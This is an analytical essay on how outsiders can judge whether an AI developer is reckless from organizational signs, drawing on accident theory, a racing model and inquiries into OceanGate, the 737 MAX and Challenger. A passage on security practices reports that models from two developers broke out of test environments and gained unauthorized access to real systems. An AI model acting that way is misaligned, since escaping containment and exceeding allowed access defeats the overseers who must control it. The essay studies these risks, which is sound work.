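# Organizational warning signs that an AI developer is reckless

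## What the six signs are and what they are meant to show

Few of the people who worry about an advanced AI system can examine it. Its developer (the company, state body or other organization that trains it) usually keeps the internal tests, training methods and model private, partly to protect its business and partly because some details would help criminals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, that the leading developers remain largely opaque to the users, insurers, investors and policymakers they affect.

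Outsiders tend to judge the developer instead of the system. They look at six signs: its safety culture, its security practices, its governance structure, its leaders' statements, departures among its safety staff, and whether it keeps its published commitments. When these look bad, people infer that the developer is reckless and then that its project is dangerous, and either inference can be wrong.

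### The six signs

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals. These conflicts matter most because almost any organization favors safety when it doesn't have to give anything up for it. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with past industrial disasters. Their examples of poor safety culture in AI include safety reviewers who cannot veto a release. They also recall that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

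Security practices are the measures a developer takes to keep thieves out and its own models contained. A thief would want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

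Governance structure is the arrangement of boards, owners and officers that determines who can stop a project. At Anthropic, for example, the board and a body of outside trustees must approve the company's risk report when the company justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to existing risks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Leadership statements are what a developer's leaders say publicly about risk. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in development, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Such a call is hard to interpret because it may be candid, but it also puts on record that the speaker knows of a serious risk while the company keeps building AI.

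Safety-staff departures are resignations or dismissals of people who work on safety. Observers often also count other researchers who give safety as their reason for leaving. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike in earlier resignations, important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

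A developer disregards its published commitments when it breaks or abandons a promise it made in public. The promises that matter most here are in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models, typically before release and sometimes during training. If a model nears the threshold, the developer promises to guard the weights more closely and add safeguards against misuse. In many frameworks, it also promises to halt if the safeguards are not ready. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated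 conditions for halting development.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and in February 2026 removed its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists at least three further revisions by May. Williams and Freund, who disliked the February change at first but later warmed to it, note that the company kept its existing safeguards, gave its reasons openly, and had always had an escape clause. Publicly revising a promise is different from quietly breaking it, and an observer who counts both as the same sign of disregard will learn less from that sign.

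### Who relies on them

Job seekers use the signs to decide whom to work for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses game theory to study how developers show good intent, and lists AI workers among the audiences, along with competitors, consumers and regulators. Investors and insurers have money at stake and few ways to check developers' claims. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem this creates, in which responsible developers pay for real safety work while less cautious ones can make similar claims while spending less.

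Regulators have written several of the signs into law. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for a framework too. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the code also calls on companies to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions internally.

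Rival developers also watch each other. Anthropic's 2023 framework let the company loosen its own restrictions in an emergency caused by a reckless competitor, which assumes the company could tell that a competitor was reckless.

Governments weighing sanctions, sabotage, force or other preventive action against a foreign project are likely to have the worst view of the evidence and the most to lose from a mistake in either direction. A job seeker who wrongly turns down a careful employer loses a job offer, whereas a government that attacks a careful project may start a war, and one that leaves a reckless project alone may be exposed to whatever it produces. So a sign that is strong enough for a job seeker to act on may be far too weak for a government.

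### Recklessness, its neighbors, and danger

Recklessness here means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk that could reasonably be reduced. This is close to the definition in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, where a reckless person is one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A negligent person should have been aware of the risk but was not.

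Suppose four developers each release a model, and each model then helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The first company was reckless, because management released the model to meet a deadline even though tests had shown the risk and a known safeguard would have reduced it. The second was ignorant, because it never thought about cyberattacks. It may deserve blame, but nobody there decided to run a known risk. The third was incompetent, because it saw the problem but built a safeguard that did not work. The fourth was unlucky, because it tested thoroughly and took every precaution a sensible expert would have recommended, but the attacker used a method nobody had foreseen. All four companies have the same incident on their records, so the incident alone cannot show which one was reckless.

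Ignorance is the hardest of these to distinguish from recklessness, because a developer can choose it. A company that suspects a problem but avoids the test that would confirm it does not strictly know about the problem. The *Model Penal Code* partly addresses this by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. Companies do face this temptation. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic revised its framework partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

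Two observers could also agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct and still disagree in good faith about whether it is reckless, because the word "reasonably" is open to dispute. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and the world would be no safer. If that is right, there is some risk that no single company can reasonably reduce, but if it is wrong, Anthropic is knowingly running a risk it could have reduced.

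Danger, unlike recklessness, is how likely a project is to cause catastrophic harm, and it depends on what the system can do as well as on how careful the developer is. In an invented example, a careless developer has a weak model whose safeguards have a 50% chance of failing in a given year, but a failure leads to catastrophe only one time in 100,000. A careful developer has a very strong model whose safeguards have a 2% chance of failing, but a failure leads to catastrophe one time in 100. The careless project's yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, and the careful project's is 1 in 5,000, which is forty times higher. None of the six signs measures capability, so even a perfect reading of them would give only part of what is needed to judge danger. California's lawmakers dealt with this by first limiting their act to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough stand-in for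 capability, and then addressing how the developers of those models behave.

### What makes a proxy reliable

A proxy is something observable used to judge something that cannot be observed directly. The nuclear experts of 1991 already understood safety culture this way. They wrote that attitudes are intangible but have tangible effects that can serve as indicators. They also saw a problem with asking people in the industry about their safety culture, predicting that everyone would answer, "But this is what we do already".

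A sign is useful evidence of recklessness only if it appears more often in reckless developers than in careful ones. For example, if researchers leave both kinds of company at the same rate because rivals offer them more money, then a resignation isn't evidence of recklessness, however alarming it looks.

A warning sign also has to be observable in time. Coxon resigned after the escapes of summer 2026, so his resignation could not have warned anyone about them, though other people had resigned from both companies over safety in earlier years. Reassuring evidence can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues caution that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

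And it has to be hard to fake. Rosenstock borrows two examples from biology. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator proves its agility, because a slow gazelle cannot make the leap. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colors, and harmless frogs can grow the same colors. A statement of ethical principles is closer to the frog. Where a signal can be faked, a cost may keep it honest, provided that careful developers can afford the cost and careless ones would find it too expensive to imitate; a signal of this kind is a costly signal. CSET distinguishes four forms of cost, each with examples from AI:

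- A developer ties its hands by making a public commitment that it would pay for breaking.
- It sinks costs at the start, for instance in testing facilities.
- It accepts costs in installments, such as continuing verification of its systems.
- It takes on reducible costs, paid up front but recoverable later, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

A safety framework belongs to the first form, which makes it weak evidence. Publishing the promise requires little of a developer at the time, and the consequences of breaking it depend on whether anyone notices and cares.

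Some of the signs are much easier to stage than others. Developers write their own frameworks and speeches, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect loss of control over AI from open sources, recommends reading companies' safety publications as critically as any other interested party's reports about itself. Resignations and security breaches are harder to stage because they reach the public whether or not the developer wants them to, though a company can still try to keep them quiet. Signs also become less informative over time. Rosenstock invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Publishing a safety framework set a company apart in 2023. California now requires one from every large developer, so careful and reckless companies alike will have one, and they can be distinguished only by what the framework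 contains and how the company behaves.

### How much one sign should change a judgment

Two numbers determine how far a sign should move an observer. The base rate is how common recklessness is among developers before anyone considers a particular sign. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears in reckless developers than in careful ones. The rule that combines them uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

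posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what the observer should believe after seeing the sign.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of developers are reckless and that a sign appears in 60% of reckless developers and 30% of careful ones. The prior odds of recklessness are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Equivalently, among 100 developers, 12 of the 20 reckless ones and 24 of the 80 careful ones show the sign, so 12 of the 36 developers with the sign are reckless.

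Seeing the sign raises the probability that a developer is reckless from 20% to 33%. This is useful, but two out of three developers that show the sign are still careful. Not seeing the sign is also modestly useful, because 8 reckless and 56 careful developers lack it, so the probability falls to 12.5%. The base rate matters as much as the sign. If only 5% of developers were reckless, the same sign would raise the probability to just under 10%. If reckless developers learned to hide the sign until only 30% of them showed it, the same share as careful developers, the likelihood ratio would drop to 1 and the sign would carry no information.

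The same rule can be used in reverse to calculate how strong a sign must be for a given use. An observer who starts at 20% and wants to be 90% sure needs a likelihood ratio of 36. If 60% of reckless developers show the sign, fewer than 2% of careful ones can show it. A job seeker needs less certainty than that, though a government considering force might want more.

All these percentages are guesses when applied to real AI developers. Only a dozen companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, and people disagree about which of them, if any, have been reckless. Better estimates of how often a sign appears in careful and careless organizations must come mostly from industries with longer records of accidents.

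## Why the signs should track danger, and why they may not

The theories of why a developer's organization might reveal danger also come from the older industries. In most of these theories, an accident starts with habits and decisions that are in place long before anything breaks, so an observer could in principle notice the danger early. Two other arguments weaken this case: that some technologies fail even under good management, and that competition can reduce safety among developers with identical motives.

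### How an organization produces an accident

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that disasters incubate. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined public inquiries into three disasters and described a common sequence. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed, because staff hold rigid assumptions, dismiss complaints from outsiders, play down emerging danger, or concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one. Finally, a trigger links these events and the defenses fail. Turner believed that one person's error could rarely cause a disaster without a large organization's resources and plenty of time, according to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective that quotes him at length.

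An outsider can see some of what Turner described, such as ignored complaints and broken regulations. But his incubating events are, by definition, ones that people fail to perceive or misread, which makes the organization ignorant and dangerous but not necessarily reckless. Kroll and colleagues argue instead that the hazards behind past disasters were well known beforehand and that people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Only if they are right would the signs of a coming accident also be signs of recklessness. Turner's decoys also make a detailed safety framework less reassuring, since it can fix everyone's attention on the dangers it names.

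In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, explained in more detail how executives' decisions lead to accidents. He separated active failures, which are operators' errors with immediate effects, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage appears only later. If senior executives set goals or divide up money, people and time badly, departments end up with too few staff, poor training or impossible schedules. People working under those conditions make more unsafe mistakes, and an accident follows when a mistake coincides with gaps in the defenses. Reason cited an industry analysis of 387 root causes behind significant events at nuclear plants. Operators initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the others began in maintenance or management.

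He also explained why executives tend to favor production over safety. Spending on production brings quick, obvious results, while successful spending on safety mostly brings an absence of accidents, which is easy to put down to luck. This part of the theory fits AI developers well, because a company sees new users and revenue within days of a release, while skipping a test usually has no visible consequences.

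Reason thought that investigators with "adequate access and system knowledge" could find latent failures before an accident, but people outside an AI company have neither. He also warned that the idea would collapse if latent failures could be identified only in hindsight. The theory that some people are accident-prone had similarly lost support when researchers found that different people had the most accidents at different times.

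Ron Westrum, another sociologist, concentrated on what happens to bad news. Westrum (2004), in *A Typology of Organisational Cultures*, argues that leaders show what they care about through rewards and punishments, that staff adjust, and that this determines whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. He distinguishes three kinds of organization:

- In a pathological organization, leaders care about personal power, and people hoard information or use it against each other.
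- In a bureaucratic one, they care about rules and departmental turf, and warnings stall in the official channels.
- In a generative one, they care about the mission, and information goes to whoever needs it.

When something looks wrong, pathological organizations suppress the evidence. Bureaucratic ones tend to contain it, reassure the public or fix only the local fault, while generative ones look for the cause and fix the problem everywhere. For example, after Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts found 20 wrong diagnoses in an audit of 279 prostate biopsies, it announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. In the early 1980s, Canada's blood authorities had reason to suspect HIV in the national supply, but they played down the doubts and kept distributing suspect products even after safer, heat-treated ones were available.

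Westrum admits that such cases are plentiful and systematic tests are rare. His best evidence is Amy Edmondson's comparison of nursing supervision in eight hospital departments. Error reports differed tenfold between the best and worst cases, and supervisors who encouraged openness received far more of them. This supports his claim about information, but the evidence linking information to safety is weaker. A 1986 study suggested that cooperation in intensive care units lowered patient mortality, but a follow-up did not support that finding. Westrum wrote that if culture matters, "it should not be so hard to detect".

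The Edmondson result also shows how an outsider can mistake a good sign for a bad one. Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents in a year and reports 15, while a careless one has 60 and reports 3. To someone who sees only the reports, the careful developer looks five times worse, although it had a third as many incidents.

Research on high-reliability organizations studied places that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents. Reason (2000) describes them as "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure". Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, a Californian electric utility and two nuclear aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that researchers credit for this safety record, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near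 misses. Backups catch errors, and people close to a problem can respond before it spreads.

La Porte's group also found that authority in these organizations shifts with the level of danger. People follow rank in quiet periods but defer to whoever has the relevant skill when work becomes intense. For example, air traffic controllers gather silently around an overloaded colleague to point out hazards on the screen. According to Reason, a casual observer mostly sees the quiet, rank-bound mode. Similarly, an AI developer's organization chart would not show an outsider whom people listen to the night before a release.

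There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to AI. Controllers and carrier crews repeat familiar tasks thousands of times and soon learn when they have made a mistake, whereas an AI developer trains a different system every few months. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, so they could not tell how many unsafe organizations had the same features. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems in general.

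### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) traced some accidents to two properties of the technology itself. The first is complexity, which lets small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which lets the effects spread before anyone can step in. When a system has both, a major accident becomes more likely over time, whatever safety measures people take. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* applies the theory to nuclear plants, air transport, weapons and banking, among other fields.

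If advanced AI belongs on that list, some risk remains even with a good safety culture. Suppose the technology itself carries a 3% yearly chance of a major accident, and carelessness adds 3 percentage points at one developer and half a point at another. Carelessness adds six times as much risk at the first developer, but its total risk of 6% is less than twice the other's 3.5%. An observer who looked only at culture would correctly identify the worse developer but greatly underestimate the risk from the better one.

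Perrow claimed less than this argument sometimes suggests. He found that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that unforeseen interactions caused a "substantial minority". In a later passage, quoted in *Barry Turner*, he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organizational and ultimately sociocultural factors. So culture is still informative, even on his account. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), Perrow also recommended dividing such systems into units joined by monitored links, despite the loss of efficiency. The technical danger is therefore partly the developer's choice. A company that gives its AI agents wide access to its computers to save time, knowing the risk, has chosen a more tightly coupled system.

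AI fits Perrow's first property, complex interactions, better than his second, tight coupling. Nobody can fully trace why a large model behaves as it does, so unforeseen interactions are likely. AI is tightly coupled only in some cases. A company can postpone a release for months or withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall stolen weights, and AI agents can act faster than a person can review their actions.

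Perrow also objected that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not, which is selection on the outcome. This matters for AI because, according to Kroll and colleagues, the preconditions of disaster, including "no bad news" cultures, constant rush and weak internal controls, are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, most technology companies show these signs without having had a disaster, and the signs are of little use for identifying the dangerous ones.

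### When the race sets the level of safety

A developer may also cut corners because its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

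A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. This means a team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. In exchange it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. Gain and cost balance when

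s = μ / (2e), up to a maximum of 1.

Both teams choose this safety level, which is 0.5 when μ = 1 and e = 1. The chance of disaster is then 50%. An observer would learn nothing by comparing the two teams' precautions, because they are identical. Adding competitors raises the chance of disaster, which reaches 80% with five teams.

If each team knows only its own capability, the two-team equilibrium becomes s = c / (1 + e), again capped at 1, and the weaker team cuts safety more. If e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, they choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins with a 60% chance of causing a disaster. An observer would correctly rate the weaker team as less careful, but all the danger comes from the stronger team because the weaker one never finishes.

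When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a team whose capability is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if its rival is at 0.4, and only 0.1 if its rival is at 0.7. Its motives are the same in both cases. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities known |
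|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity always helps, and ignorance of capability is always safest. Which of the two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Real AI companies learn a lot about each other from released models, so they are probably closest to the last column, although each keeps stronger models private.

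Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including equal enmity among all teams and an immediate jump to equilibrium. Others matter at least as much here. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a developer in third place can release a dangerous AI system or have its weights stolen. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, though in reality some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Most importantly, the teams have identical preferences, so the model shows that a race is enough to produce low safety but not that character makes no difference. If one developer would much rather see a rival succeed safely than risk a disaster, and another would not, their conduct should differ, and the signs would reflect some of that difference. An observer still has to compare each developer with others in a similar position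 in the race before blaming its leaders.

### What each sign costs to fake

Even where developers differ, a reckless one has reason to look careful. Whether a signal exposes it depends on what the signal costs each developer and what a reputation for care is worth. Suppose the reputation brings in $50 million a year, and opening records to independent auditors costs a careful developer $10 million in staff time. A reckless developer would pay the same $10 million plus $80 million to repair what the auditors would otherwise expose, so it keeps its records closed. Publishing a statement of principles costs either developer $1 million, so both publish one.

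An audit helps outsiders identify a careful developer because it costs a reckless one more. Spending on a safety conference is a weaker sign, since a rich and reckless company can easily outspend a poor and careful one. If the reputation gained from the audit became worth $100 million, the reckless developer would accept the audit too. Outsiders could no longer use it to tell the two apart, but the reckless developer would have had to fix its faults to pass.

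By this standard, the six signs rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgment based on incentives, since nobody has measured how hard each sign is to fake.

| Sign | What a reckless developer must do to look careful | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership statements | Say the right things | Very low |
| Published commitments | Make vague promises, or revise them before breaking them | Low |
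| Governance structure | Create boards and committees that never overrule management | Low to moderate |
| Safety culture | Keep staff from contradicting the official account | Moderate |
| Safety-staff departures | Persuade or pay worried employees to stay, or to leave quietly | Moderate to high |
| Security practices | Withstand real attackers | High |

Most of these signs also come in versions that are easier or harder to fake. A board that has stopped a release is much stronger evidence than one that has the power to do so only on paper. A security policy is as easy to write as a speech, and security is hard to fake only when it is judged by the results of attacks, provided that someone detects the attacks and reports them. A developer can also easily avoid safety resignations by never hiring anyone who worries about safety.

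Outside assessment could make several of the easily faked signs harder to fake, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

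### What happens once developers know they are graded

Grading developers on these signs changes what they do, sometimes for the better. If customers start to demand strong security and a careless developer builds it in response, observers can no longer use security to tell that developer from its rivals, but the world is safer.

Perhaps more often, a developer improves the sign without reducing the risk. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations that treat risk management as an end in itself, with little connection to reducing risk. Their example is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The version in the MAX-8 differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer could similarly cite good test results for an earlier model as evidence that a new one is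 safe.

Grading developers can also increase the danger. If investors or journalists mark a developer down for each incident it reports, managers learn to discourage reports, and the staff who could have fixed the problems stop hearing about them. On Westrum's account, that pushes an organization toward the pathological end of his scale. Incident counts are therefore a poor basis for grades, even though they look more objective than most alternatives.

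Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures rather than check only those a company has selected, and to protect the criteria against gaming. An outsider without an auditor's access can instead watch how a developer responds to bad news whose timing it does not control, such as a leak, a resignation or an outside researcher's discovery of a flaw. The developer has less time to stage its response, and Westrum's theory predicts that careful and careless organizations will respond differently. But Westrum lists public relations as one of the possible responses, and in the first week a reassuring statement can look like a real inquiry. An observer may have to wait months to see whether the developer fixed anything beyond the publicized fault.

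## What accident inquiries found

Accident investigators can demand records and question staff under oath, so they learn far more about an organization than outsiders did beforehand. Their reports can show which signs appeared before a disaster, how early, and who was in a position to notice them. The cases here come from deep-sea tourism, aviation, spaceflight and offshore oil. None involved anything like the theft of model weights, so they offer evidence on the other five signs but not on security practices.

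### OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible whose hull was a carbon fiber cylinder capped with titanium domes. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded and killed all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticizes the company's engineering and its reading of data from sensors in the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) agrees, and adds that one of the primary causes was a workplace where people feared being fired for raising safety concerns.

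OceanGate is the strongest case for the warning signs. People usually cite four: the company fired a safety specialist, went without certification, received a warning letter from its own industry, and had a chief executive who boasted of breaking rules. All four are real, though some details differ from the popular version.

The specialist was David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, who was responsible for the safety of crew and clients. On January 18, 2018, he gave management an inspection report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later, almost five and a half years before the accident. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. OceanGate then asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan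 whistleblower*, and in June it sued him. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. It emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the Coast Guard concluded from a forensic search that the message never arrived. Lochridge gave up his complaint in December.

He had inspected an earlier hull than the one that imploded, but the earlier hull failed too. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible heard loud cracking during a test dive and told Rush that it suggested a flaw in one part of the hull. Less than six weeks later, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate told its customers that it had canceled that summer's expedition because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack.

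OceanGate chose not to seek approval for Titan from a classification society, a private body that checks a vessel's design and construction against technical rules. One society had approved an earlier OceanGate submersible. In 2019 the company asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas, learned that it would need classification, and never followed up. Outsiders could have found out that Titan lacked this approval, and passengers signed waivers that described it as experimental. The lack of approval was also an informative warning sign, because the Coast Guard credits the protocols that OceanGate bypassed with helping to give commercial submersibles a strong safety record.

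More than 20 submersible professionals signed the letter, which warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. The exhibit list in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* dates it to March 27, 2018. Members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted the letter, but the society never formally sent it because its board thought this would break the society's bylaws. A draft reached Rush anyway, and he phoned the committee chairman to complain. The press published the letter only after Titan disappeared.

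In a 2021 interview, about two years before the accident, Rush said he wanted to be remembered as an innovator and added, "I've broken some rules to make this." The remark is weak evidence alone, because many company founders talk this way about rules that don't protect anyone, but it meant more to a listener who knew that no classification society had certified Titan.

Other signs were hidden or looked reassuring. OceanGate's board included a retired Coast Guard admiral, but he told investigators that he had no marine safety background when he joined, and witnesses described meetings at which Rush simply announced his plans. Four pages of the company's 155-page safety manual dealt with diving. A company rule said that three serious safety problems, or "strikes", would cancel a dive, but the Coast Guard found no dive canceled for that reason. Rush fired a director of engineering who had refused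 to approve the 2019 expedition. A later director of engineering left in early 2023 because safety standards were falling, and Rush kept the post empty for that year's dives.

The evidence on whether Rush was reckless is mixed. Experts had warned him repeatedly, and he could have reduced the risk by testing the hull more thoroughly or having it classified. But he rode in Titan himself, which suggests he believed it was safe. The two main inquiries also differ in emphasis. The Coast Guard describes a deliberate strategy of avoiding oversight, and would have asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case had he survived. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in 2026, emphasizes groupthink, the concentration of power in one person, and a gradual drift toward danger under financial pressure. It concludes that by 2023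 OceanGate probably no longer had the expertise to understand the risk. But the company had lost that expertise partly by firing or overruling the people who had it, so Rush was largely responsible for its ignorance.

The four warning signs at OceanGate all came from one man's determination to go ahead without outside interference, so once an observer knew about that determination, each further sign added less evidence of recklessness. If the signs had been independent, and each three times as common in reckless companies as in careful ones, together they would have multiplied the odds of recklessness by 81. The technical warnings were more independent, because Lochridge and the other submersible's owner had each examined Titan or dived in it.

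### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS received a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the fullest account of Boeing's conduct in September 2020.

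Many of the signs were present at Boeing, but almost all were visible only inside the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the government's behalf reported possible undue pressure. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager, urged the head of the 737 program to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes.

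Outsiders knew that Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus and that its own employees carried out some of the government's certification work. Both facts were also true of airliners that turned out to be safe, so neither would have helped outsiders much in identifying an unsafe one. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's suppression of safety work on MCAS. The public could see the pressure, which most manufacturers face to some degree, but not the suppression.

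The first crash let outsiders see how Boeing handled bad news when it could not choose the timing. Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, started work on a software fix, and continued to assure the public, falsely, that the airplane was safe. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the airplanes keep flying. The fix was still unfinished when the second airplane crashed, so an observer who waited to see whether Boeing would solve the problem would not have found out before then.

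### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had failed in cold weather. A presidential commission under William Rogers found that engineers had known for years that the joint did not work as designed. They had first seen gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in November 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

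In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people involved had largely followed the rules. She had begun her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. The launch waivers looked especially bad, because NASA had formally restricted launches in 1985 over the O-rings and a manager had then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. But Vaughan discovered that a waiver was itself an official procedure with its own review and paperwork.

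She called what went wrong the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from their original safety standard as normal. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers studied it, calculated that the seal had enough margin to survive it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely with similar damage, which engineers now expected. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and widened the limits again. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, and hardly anyone compared the latest with the original standard.

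This makes the warning signs harder to use, because an organization can become very dangerous while following its rules and documenting its decisions. An outside auditor would have found a great deal of compliance at NASA. The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose each new model misbehaves slightly more in testing than the last, and reviewers approve each one because its predecessor did no harm. The company might never violate its safety framework, and its staff might never feel that they were gambling.

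Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the evening before the launch. She argued that even that evening the participants were following NASA's usual standards of proof, since the engineers suspected that cold was the problem but didn't have the data to demonstrate it. Boisjoly and many writers on engineering ethics blame the managers, who heard a clear recommendation not to launch and could have reduced the risk by waiting. By the definition of recklessness used here, the critics have the better case about that evening. But this kind of evidence would have given an observer less than a day's warning, and only if the observer was on the telephone call.

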